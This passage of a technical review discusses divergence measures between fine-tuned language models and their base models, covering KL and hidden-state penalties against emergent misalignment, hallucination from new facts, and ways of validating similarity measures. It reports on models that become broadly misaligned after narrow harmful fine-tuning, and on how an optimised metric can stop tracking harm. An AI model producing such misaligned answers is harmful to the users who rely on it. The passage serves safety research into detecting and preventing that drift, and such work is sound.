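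When an internal measure shows a change that a behavioural score does not, the change may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or the score may be unable to detect its effect. Comparing the output probabilities as well, as Malhotra and colleagues did, helps to distinguish these two cases.

### Penalising divergence to prevent misalignment

If a measure tracks harm, a developer might try to prevent the harm by keeping the measure low during training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this with an output measure and a hidden-state measure. Both methods add a penalty to the usual training loss:

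$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathcal{L} + 0.1\;\mathrm{KL}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LDIFS}} = \mathcal{L} + 1.0\;\|h^{\mathrm{ft}}-h^{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2.$$

One method penalises the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its reference model on the training data. Another, LDIFS, penalises the squared L2 distance between their hidden states at every fifth layer and all token positions.

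Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on four datasets with subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. A language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions, which measure broad harm, and to further questions from the same field as the training data. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged misaligned.

| Training data | General: no penalty | General: KL | General: LDIFS | Same field: no penalty | Same field: KL | Same field: LDIFS |
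|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 53.0 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 51.3 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

The KL penalty removed 90–92% of the broad misalignment, but also 31–62% of the behaviour that the data was meant to teach. Kaczér and colleagues consider the second reduction a drawback, because a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models wants to prevent misalignment without affecting the customer's own task.

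The KL penalty interfered much more with learning on a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues created algebra problems in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three swapped versions from 0–1% to 30–38%, but with the penalty it stayed at 0–1%. The original model never correctly answered a set of questions in Faroese, but training raised accuracy to 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In a reinforcement-learning test on school maths, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%.

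The total failure on swapped symbols is worse than the size of the penalty would suggest. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a single wrong token the rest. If the loss and the penalty are averages over the same tokens and the coefficient is 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives the right token a probability of about 0.9, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses. The penalty should therefore make the model less certain without preventing it from learning. The failure may depend on how the researchers scaled the penalty or how long they trained, and they ran each of these settings only once.

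With LDIFS, broad misalignment was about as common as with no penalty, and the model learned the swapped symbols just as well. Restraining hidden states may not prevent misalignment, or the penalty may have hardly restrained them. Kaczér and colleagues chose the coefficient after trying several, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The few extremely long vectors that language models produce at the start of a text could also have dominated the squared distance, leaving the rest free to move. Comparing how far the hidden states moved with and without LDIFS would help decide between these explanations.

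Two other methods reduced broad misalignment without penalising a general distance. The first adds an "evil" direction to the hidden states during training, so that training is less likely to change the weights in ways that produce it. This lowered broad misalignment to between 0.1% and 1.8%, and the model still learned the swapped symbols. But in the reinforcement-learning test, accuracy stayed at its untrained level of 66%, and a stronger vector lowered it to 38%.

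The second method mixes 5% of ordinary, well-behaved examples into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that got a much higher probability from an aligned model than from deliberately misaligned ones, and left out refusals. Broad misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the models still learned both the narrow behaviour and the swapped symbols. Here the difference in output probabilities was more useful for choosing data than for limiting training.

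A KL penalty may also protect a model only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread after very little training without the penalty.

Elcock and colleagues tested KL penalties on ordinary maths and programming data. In two models with 3 billion parameters, a coefficient of 0.5 reduced the average change in alignment scores from 4.7 to 2.3 percentage points. The penalty pulled scores back towards their original values whether they had improved or worsened, so it also undid some of the benefits of training.

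### The same idea applied to hallucination

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat these errors as forgetting and use a KL penalty to reduce them. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other questions it could already answer. Accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93% while the model was learning the format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorised the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data didn't include the unknown facts.

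Their remedy, self-distillation, penalises divergence from an early snapshot of the fine-tuned model instead of from the original. They train for one epoch on known facts, which teaches the format, and freeze a copy. They then train on everything, with a penalty on KL(snapshot‖model). The loss of accuracy fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. The choice of reference helps to explain why the penalty limited learning so little. A penalty measured from the original model would also have penalised the change in format, which was harmless and useful.

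Restraining the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues tried several methods, including LoRA, weight decay and a penalty on the squared distance from a snapshot's weights. Accuracy on the test questions ended at 78–84% with these methods, compared with 91% for self-distillation. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' table, in which weight change was a poor predictor.

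Kaplan and colleagues then tested which new facts cause the losses. They invented 10,000 places, assigned each to a real country and varied how much the names resembled real ones. Names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of real place names, lowered the model's score on real places by 10.3 points. Random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" lowered it by 2.1 points, and mixtures of the two fell in between. With a million new facts, the score dropped by 39 points for realistic names and by at most 4 for codes.

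They explain this by treating the model's factual memory as a matrix that maps a vector k for each subject to the logits of possible answers. A small training step on a new fact, with subject vector k_new and answer a, changes the logit of answer y for an old subject by

$$\eta\;\big[u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar u)\big]\;\big[k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}\big].$$

Here η is the learning rate, u is an answer's unembedding vector, and ū is the average unembedding under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. This damage occurs through changes in the logits, which a KL penalty restrains directly. A penalty on the size of the weight change is the same for harmful and harmless updates of equal size.

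The theory predicts which names will cause more forgetting, but not how much. At the last layer, the average cosine similarity with real cities was 0.71 for realistic names and 0.45 for codes, a much smaller difference than the fivefold one in forgetting. Part of the 0.45 may come from a component that all hidden states share.

The hidden states also tracked forgetting in this experiment. Kaplan and colleagues measured their cosine distance from the original model's at layer 14, using the subjects of the test questions. The distance rose to about 0.05 in every condition during the first epoch, while the model was learning the format. It then rose to about 0.11 with realistic names alone, but stayed near 0.05 with codes or with realistic names and self-distillation.

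The first 0.05 of movement was harmless, but the next 0.06 came with a large loss of facts, so no fixed distance separates safe training from harmful training. The measure probably worked here because the researchers computed it on the facts the model was at risk of losing. An average over general text could have missed the difference.

### Why a penalised measure can stop tracking harm

Most of the evidence that KL predicts forgetting comes from training without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty in their reinforcement learning on language models, and only one of their five methods for the toy network included one. KL can become a worse predictor of forgetting when training penalises it, an example of Goodhart's law.

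Suppose a model can learn a new task in two ways. The first gives a KL from the reference model of 3 nats on both new-task and old-task prompts. The second gives 1 nat on new-task prompts and 5 on old-task prompts. If ordinary training always takes the first route, with some runs going further along it than others, new-task KL will perfectly predict old-task KL across runs. A penalty on new-task KL favours the second route, which lowers new-task KL from 3 nats to 1 but raises old-task KL from 3 to 5.

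This can happen without anyone intending it, because gradient descent reduces whatever is in the loss, and the old prompts aren't in it. That may be why the penalty on current-task prompts didn't prevent forgetting in Luo and colleagues' experiments, though the new prompts may also have had too little in common with the old ones. The penalty also made the new tasks harder to learn. Chen and colleagues likewise found that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made no difference to forgetting. They attribute reinforcement learning's low forgetting to training the model on its own current answers, which suggests that a low KL may be partly a by-product of whatever protects the old skills.

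Keeping the KL low on the training data sometimes also limits changes in behaviour on other inputs. Self-distillation kept the KL low on the training questions and also preserved facts that weren't among them. Half of the training questions asked about known facts of the same kinds as the test questions, so it was hard for the model to keep the KL low on them while forgetting the other facts. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty reduced harm on general questions even though it covered only narrow training data. One possible reason is that broad misalignment comes from a general shift in the model's character, which also raises the KL on the training data.

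A penalty is therefore safest when its inputs resemble the prompts on which the developer wants to preserve the model's behaviour. Even then, the penalised KL is no longer independent evidence that training went well. Developers who report it should also report a measure that training didn't optimise, such as the KL on a separate set of old prompts, and direct tests of the behaviour.

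## How can a divergence measure be validated?

Anyone can check a thermometer in melting ice, because the ice is at 0 °C whatever the thermometer shows. A divergence measure has no such fixed point, apart from the trivial one that two identical models should score zero. Nobody has an independent true value of how different two models are, so every test substitutes something that researchers can observe. There are four common substitutes:

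- **Sensitivity:** the measure should rise after a change that is known to matter, such as deleting information the model needs.
- **Specificity:** the measure should stay low after a change that doesn't matter, such as a new random seed.
- **Rank correlation:** across many models, a larger divergence should go with a larger difference in behaviour.
- **Design:** models trained in deliberately different ways should be further apart than models trained in the same way.

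All four depend on somebody's judgement about which differences matter. A measure can pass for one kind of behaviour and fail for another.

### Deleting parts of a representation

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) borrowed the terms sensitivity and specificity from statistics and applied them to CKA, Procrustes distance and several versions of CCA. The best CCA version was projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation.

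The specificity test used pairs of BERT models pretrained with different seeds. Such models make similar predictions, so layer 7 of one should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model. PWCCA failed, placing the two layer 7s further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same model. CKA placed them closer together than layers 4 and 7, or 7 and 10, of one model. Procrustes distance placed them closer together than two layers of one model only when those layers were at least four or five apart.

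To test sensitivity, the researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that had the least variation. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from the remaining components whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Its accuracy was 80% with all components present, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how much they had to delete before each measure exceeded its noise floor, the average distance between models trained with different seeds.

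| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

By the time CKA detected the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA responded late because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 100 along one direction and 9 along each of ten others. Deleting the ten smaller directions removes 47% of the total variance, but CKA falls only to 0.96, because the large direction has a weight of 10,000 and each small one has a weight of 81. Procrustes distance, with both matrices scaled to the same magnitude, rises to 0.74 out of a possible 1.41.

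These thresholds may not hold for fine-tuned models. The noise floor comes from separately pretrained models, which never shared a coordinate system. Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model are probably much closer together, which would lower the noise floor, so CKA distance might exceed it after far less damage.

### Correlating distance with behaviour

Ding and colleagues then replaced these two tests with a procedure that gives a number:

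1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some way, such as the layer, the seed or the number of deleted components.
2. Choose one as the reference, usually the one with the highest score on the behaviour of interest.
3. For every other representation, calculate its distance from the reference and the absolute difference between their scores.
4. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the score differences.

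The best model serves as the reference because two poor models can have the same score and make completely different mistakes. The distance between them would then be large and the score difference zero, although nothing is wrong with the measure.

The table gives the rank correlations (Spearman's ρ) for their language models.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
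| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

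Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, although it was the best only in the row for antonyms. The high values in the first three rows come from very large differences, such as that between an early layer and a late one.

The test in the fourth row is closest to comparing fine-tuned language models. It uses 100 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They all did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. The distances partly predicted these differences, even though the researchers calculated them from ordinary pairs alone. This gives some hope that distances can help detect side effects when we don't know where to look.

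Changing the seed sometimes changes a model's behaviour, which complicates the specificity test. A measure that responds to the seed may be detecting a real change in behaviour, and a noise floor built from models that differ only in seed can include differences that users would care about. Researchers should therefore run the same behavioural tests on the noise-floor models as on the models they are investigating.

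The correlations in the last two rows were close to useless. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little, or that it is harder to account for both kinds of seed at once. They leave these cases as a challenge for future measures.

The reference had the highest score on all of these benchmarks, so every difference was a loss. When the reference is the model before fine-tuning, some differences are improvements. The absolute difference is the same for a 10-point gain and a 10-point loss, which is reasonable for measuring how much behaviour changed but not for an alarm meant to detect losses.

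### Building in the differences

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) expanded this approach into a benchmark of six tests and applied them to 24 similarity measures on text, images and graphs. Two of the tests use models that differ only in their seed. One correlates similarity with the difference in the models' accuracy, and the other with differences between their individual answers, which can be large even when accuracy is equal.

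The other four tests use a known difference. In three of them, the researchers trained groups of models differently and checked whether models within a group were more similar than models from different groups. Some groups learned from partly random labels, some from texts containing a shortcut that gave away the answer, and some from texts altered to varying degrees. The last test checks whether layers further apart in a model are less similar.

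No measure was best in all three domains. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. Even the leading measures are uneven, as the results for BERT on film reviews show. In every column, 1 is a perfect result.

| Measure | Accuracy difference | Output difference | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered texts | Layer order |
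|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, scaled | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, unscaled | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

CKA was the best measure for language overall, but it had essentially no correlation with differences in accuracy here. PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly but did worst on almost everything else. The two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether the researcher first scales the matrices to the same magnitude, yet one separated the models trained on random labels much better than the other. So a recommendation such as "use CKA for language" is a weak reason to trust CKA for any particular behaviour.

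The benchmark has some large gaps for fine-tuning. Five of its six tests use only the last hidden layer, and the test of layer order compares layers within one model. The benchmark therefore can't validate an aggregation rule or a depth profile that compares two models. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, explains that the last layer feeds directly into the classifier, so using it keeps the tests tied to the model's predictions. The language models all classify text instead of generating it, and the largest, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters. The tests also compare fine-tuned models with one another, not with the model they started from.

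A built-in difference can also fail as a standard. Klabunde and colleagues checked that their models behaved as intended, but acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns. If a model ignores the shortcut in its training data, a measure would be right to group it with models trained without a shortcut, but that grouping would be scored as an error.

### Why behaviour can't simply replace the measure

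One way to try to avoid the validation problem is to define the difference between two representations by what a network can do with them. In model stitching, for example, the researcher feeds the hidden states from the first part of one network into the second part of another, through an affine map trained for the task. If the combined network is accurate, the representations count as similar.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, gave stitching a very easy test on image classifiers. Within a single network, each layer should be most similar to itself. CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA passed every time. Stitching passed for 64% of layers in one type of network and 24% in a vision transformer. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to the trained map, which learns to produce vectors that the second part never normally receives but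 that still lead to the correct label.

A related fault is that two image models can look similar under stitching even though they rely on different cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes a stricter version of stitching, but judges it by whether the results match intuition, because it also lacks an objective standard.

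Ding and colleagues add that a few probes may miss some differences between two representations. Defining similarity by behaviour would therefore give up a main advantage of divergence measures, their ability to detect changes nobody thought to test.

### What weakens a test on fine-tuned models

The simplest way to test a divergence measure is to fine-tune some models and correlate divergence with a behavioural score across their checkpoints. However, the correlation can be strong even when the measure has no practical value.

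Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so treating them as independent can make a correlation look more certain than it is. Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints from each of 10 runs and finds a correlation of 0.4. With 200 independent points, the 95% interval would be about 0.28 to 0.51. If the checkpoints within a run are nearly identical, the effective sample size is closer to 10, and the interval is about −0.31 to 0.82. Pairs of models have the same problem, since 10 models form 45 pairs that share members. Ding and colleagues warn that shared pretraining seeds invalidate the usual significance tests on some of their own benchmarks. Resampling whole runs instead of single checkpoints gives a better interval.

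Training length is a more serious problem because it usually increases both divergence and behavioural change. The table below uses invented numbers for 12 separate runs, four at each of three lengths. Each cell gives the divergence, then the percentage-point loss of accuracy on old tasks.

| Training steps | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01, 1 | 0.01, 3 | 0.03, 1 | 0.03, 3 | 0 |
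| 1,000 | 0.05, 5 | 0.05, 7 | 0.07, 5 | 0.07, 7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.09, 9 | 0.09, 11 | 0.11, 9 | 0.11, 11 | 0 |
| All runs | | | | | 0.91 |

Across all 12 runs, a straight line fitted to divergence accounts for 84% of the variation in forgetting, but the number of training steps alone accounts for 91%. Among runs of the same length, higher divergence doesn't go with more forgetting, so the measure wouldn't help a developer choose between two models trained for 1,000 steps.

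The pooled correlation can still be useful. An outside auditor may not know how long a developer trained a model, and could use divergence as a proxy for training length. Longer training may also cause forgetting by moving the hidden states, in which case comparing only runs of equal length removes part of a real effect. The correlation within each length shows only whether the measure adds anything to what the developer already knows. Differences in learning rate, amount of data and training method can confound the pooled correlation in the same way as training length. In the studies of forgetting and misalignment, for example, supervised fine-tuning often moved the model further and changed its behaviour more than reinforcement learning did.

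Noise in behavioural scores can also make a divergence measure look less predictive than it is. On a test of 200 questions, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, half of the observed variance is noise, and a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.57. Saturated scores are worse, because if every model refuses 99–100% of harmful requests, there is almost no variation for a measure to predict.

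Probes can even show a trend that isn't there. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) trained two probes on identical embeddings to classify customers' banking questions. The weaker probe, trained on 2,000 examples with a fixed setting for regularisation (a penalty that limits overfitting), was 63.5% accurate. The stronger probe, trained on 10,000 examples with a setting chosen by cross-validation, was 92% accurate. As Tonmoy fine-tuned the underlying model, the weaker probe's accuracy rose to about 78%, while the stronger probe's hardly changed. A researcher using only the weaker probe would have found a strong correlation between divergence and an improvement that probably didn't exist.

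The last weakness is that researchers can choose among many possible scores. Five distances, seven aggregation rules and four sets of probe inputs give 140 combinations. These overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent attempts, but even 20 independent scores with no relation to behaviour have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. Across 10 runs, the best of those 20 would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with behaviour. Fitting a weight for every layer is even riskier, because with 32 weights and only 20 runs, some combination can reproduce almost any set of behavioural scores exactly.

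### A placebo for drift

In medicine, a placebo shows how much patients improve without the active ingredient. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, October 2026) applied this idea to changes in hidden states. The study kept the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B frozen and adapted the model by changing what came before the input. The model's task was to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening and so on.

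The experiment compared three methods with a placebo. The first method rewrote the instruction in ordinary language, the second added learned vectors at the input, and the third gave learned vectors to the attention step in every layer. The placebo was padding, which made the prompt longer without adapting it to the task. The three methods raised the score from 0.61 to 0.66, 0.80 and 0.81 respectively (1 is perfect) with the most training data, while padding lowered it.

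The table compares the resulting movement of the last prompt token's hidden state. The first two columns give the share of the average squared movement that comes from a single vector added to every example. The last column gives the average cosine similarity with the original hidden state.

| Change to the prompt | Shared movement, layer 6 | Shared movement, layer 18 | Cosine similarity, layer 18 |
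|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instruction | 96% | 64% | 0.90 |
| Learned vectors at the input | 97% | 57% | 0.83 |
| Learned vectors in every layer | 98% | 68% | 0.50 |
| Padding | 95% | 48% | 0.96 |

Padding reproduced much of the pattern seen with real adaptation. In early layers, nearly all of the movement was a shared shift, whether or not the change was useful. At layer 18, the rest of the movement was spread over about 500 directions for padding and between 476 and 573 for the three methods. A probe trained on the original hidden states worked less well after both padding and real adaptation. Anyone who saw only these results for one of the methods might have taken them as evidence that the model had learned the task.

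Aleksandrov and colleagues conclude that padding also reproduces the distance, but the last column is weaker evidence for that, because padding moved the hidden state less than any of the useful methods did. They argue more convincingly that distance and quality don't rise together, since padding moved the model a little and made it worse, while the rewritten instruction moved it further and made it better. Padding also changed the model's behaviour, so it isn't a fully inert placebo.

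The researchers also tested which part of the movement affects the answer. Adding the average shift to the original hidden state once, at the end of the prompt, recovered about 2% of the improvement in score, no more than a random vector of the same length did. The difference for each individual example was far more effective. Taking the difference between two adapted versions of the same example after the 21st of the model's 26 layers, and adding it to one of them, closed 83–92% of the gap between their next-token predictions, measured by KL. A large effect is unsurprising with only five layers left, but the contrast suggests that the average shift, which is easy to measure, may be the wrong part to measure.

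Because the weights never changed, these results can't show how well a placebo would imitate fine-tuning. The closest equivalent of a placebo is a copy of the model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on harmless, irrelevant data. Ciaperoni and colleagues similarly argue that explaining a changed behaviour requires placebo controls, to separate the effect of the particular intervention from the drift that any training causes.

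### Equal movement, unequal damage

Tonmoy compared different ways of changing the weights of E5, a model that turns texts into vectors so that a search engine can find relevant documents. One version was trained further to match queries with passages, as E5 already had been. Another was trained to fill in masked words in the same passages. A third had random noise added to its weights, and a fourth had random low-rank matrices added. The table compares each with the original, using CKA and the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same. The last two columns give the change in search quality on two benchmarks, in percentage points.

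| Change to the weights | Neighbours kept | CKA | Web search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank matrices | 97% | 1.00 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Matching queries (LoRA) | 60% | 0.88 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Matching queries (all weights) | 57% | 0.85 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise | 57% | 0.88 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia | 48% | 0.82 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, search passages | 43% | 0.81 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

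Tonmoy argues that about the same amount of movement can leave search quality almost intact or damage it badly, depending on the training objective. In the clearest example, random noise had almost the same CKA as query matching but damaged medical search nearly five times as much.

The comparison with masked-word training is less clear, because those models had also moved further. CKA ranks the six changes in nearly the same order as their effect on web search, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but it doesn't reflect how much those effects differ in size. CKA is only 0.03 lower for the model trained on Wikipedia than for the full query-matching model, yet the damage to web search is more than three times as large.

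A second experiment, on BERT, shows that the measure can't indicate whether movement helps or harms performance. Masked-word training kept 84% of neighbours and improved medical search by 1.2 points, while training on query matching kept only 32% and improved it by 16 points. The model that had moved further was much better, but its behaviour had also changed more, as Ding and colleagues' procedure would require.

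Tonmoy concludes that geometric measures can detect change but can't estimate its effect without calibration data, such as known results for similar training on the same task. Knowing how the new training objective relates to the original one would also help. This conclusion seems right, although the evidence comes from one author's experiments on two text encoders, and chat models may differ. It also agrees with the forgetting studies, which found that the same amount of internal movement in a language model could be harmless or harmful depending on the training.

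Tonmoy scaled the random low-rank matrices to change each layer's weights by as much as the query-matching LoRA did, but they hardly moved the embeddings. A placebo matched on the size of the weight change may therefore be far too weak. If the claim is about movement in the hidden states, the placebo has to produce equal movement there.

### Designing a sound test

Suppose a researcher proposes a score that combines distances from all layers and claims that it predicts how much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. In a sound test, the researcher writes down three things before any training: every choice behind the score, including any weights on the distances; the behavioural test; and the result that would count as failure.

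Tonmoy did this for several experiments. For masked-word training on search passages, a drop of at least 5 points would suggest that the objective caused the damage, and a result within the original model's margin of error would suggest that unfamiliar text caused it. The drop was 10.2 points, which supported the first explanation. In the BERT experiment, the planned comparison was valid only if the model kept between 28% and 36% of its neighbours. It kept 84%, so Tonmoy had to report that the strict test had failed, a result that would have been easy to leave out without that requirement.

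*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) offers a useful design for the training runs. The study measures behaviour (how often a model's answers are aligned), but the same runs could test a divergence score. It keeps the size of the training set fixed and varies the share of harmful advice in it (the "dose"). The main comparisons use a copy of the model fine-tuned only on correct advice as the reference. This separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. The study also runs the unmodified model in every session.

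A series of doses can show how much harmful data it takes before a measure responds. If the number of steps is the same at every dose, training length can't explain an increase. The full set of runs would then include several controls:

| Runs | Alternative explanation they test |
|---|---|
| Same data, new seed | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Harmless data, same number of steps | Any fine-tuning raises the score |
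| Random weight changes with equal movement in the hidden states | Any movement raises the score |
| Several training lengths at every dose | The score only reflects training length |

Four doses, three lengths and five seeds require 60 runs for each model, or 240 for four models. Billa's study of depth profiles had the same number of runs, so such a test is feasible for small models, though it would take a lot of compute for large ones.

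Shuffling the inputs is a cheaper control, but it tests something else. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recalibrates similarity scores by randomly mismatching the inputs of the two models many times. If s is the observed score, s_max the highest possible score and τ a threshold that few of the shuffled scores exceed, then

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

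A CKA of 0.95 becomes 0.75 if τ is 0.8, but 0.94 if τ is 0.2. This rescaling makes scores from models of different widths and depths easier to compare. However, it tests whether two models are more similar than unrelated ones would be, and a fine-tuned model and its reference almost always are. Further training runs are needed to determine whether they differ more than two ordinary training runs do.

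The harmless runs can also be used to set an alarm threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among 20 harmless runs, a new harmless run of the same kind has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it. The share of harmful runs above the threshold at each dose then measures sensitivity. Suppose 3 of 20 runs exceed it at a dose of 10%, and 17 of 20 at a dose of 50%. The score would be a reasonable alarm for heavily contaminated data but nearly useless for lightly contaminated data, a difference that a single correlation would not show.

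Researchers need to test any fitted weights on models and behaviours they didn't use for fitting. For example, they could fit the weights using refusals in Llama and Qwen models, then test them on sycophancy and false medical advice in Gemma and OLMo models. Holding out a few runs from the same model isn't enough, because the weights may depend on where that model represents refusals. The weights also have to be a function of relative depth so that they can apply to models with different numbers of layers.

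The score should then be compared with simpler predictors. Suppose that on the held-out models, a forecast based on training steps misses the change in refusals by 4.0 percentage points on average. Adding the output KL on the probe inputs reduces the error to 3.0 points, and also adding the multi-layer score reduces it to 2.9. That improvement would hardly justify recording hidden states at every layer, even if the score correlated strongly with behaviour on its own. If the error fell to 2.0 points instead, the hidden states would contain useful information that is missing from the outputs on those texts. Both measures should use the same probe inputs, because the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of formula. In one of Tonmoy's tests, the share of neighbours kept by a single image-model checkpoint fell by 67% on images from the training data and by 29% on general images.

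Finally, researchers can intervene on the model to test whether the movement that the score measures contributes to the behaviour. A fine-tuned model and its reference usually share a coordinate system, so researchers can move hidden states back towards their original values without training a map between the two models, or scale the fine-tuning component as Nuti and colleagues did. If the score attributes most of the change to layers 20 to 24, undoing the movement there should restore more refusals than undoing an equally large movement at other layers or along random directions. Researchers also have to check that the model still answers ordinary questions sensibly, because a broken model may appear to refuse everything.

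A score that fails this last test can still be a useful warning sign if it predicts the behaviour of new models. But a developer who trains a model to lower the score has no reason to expect the model's behaviour to improve.
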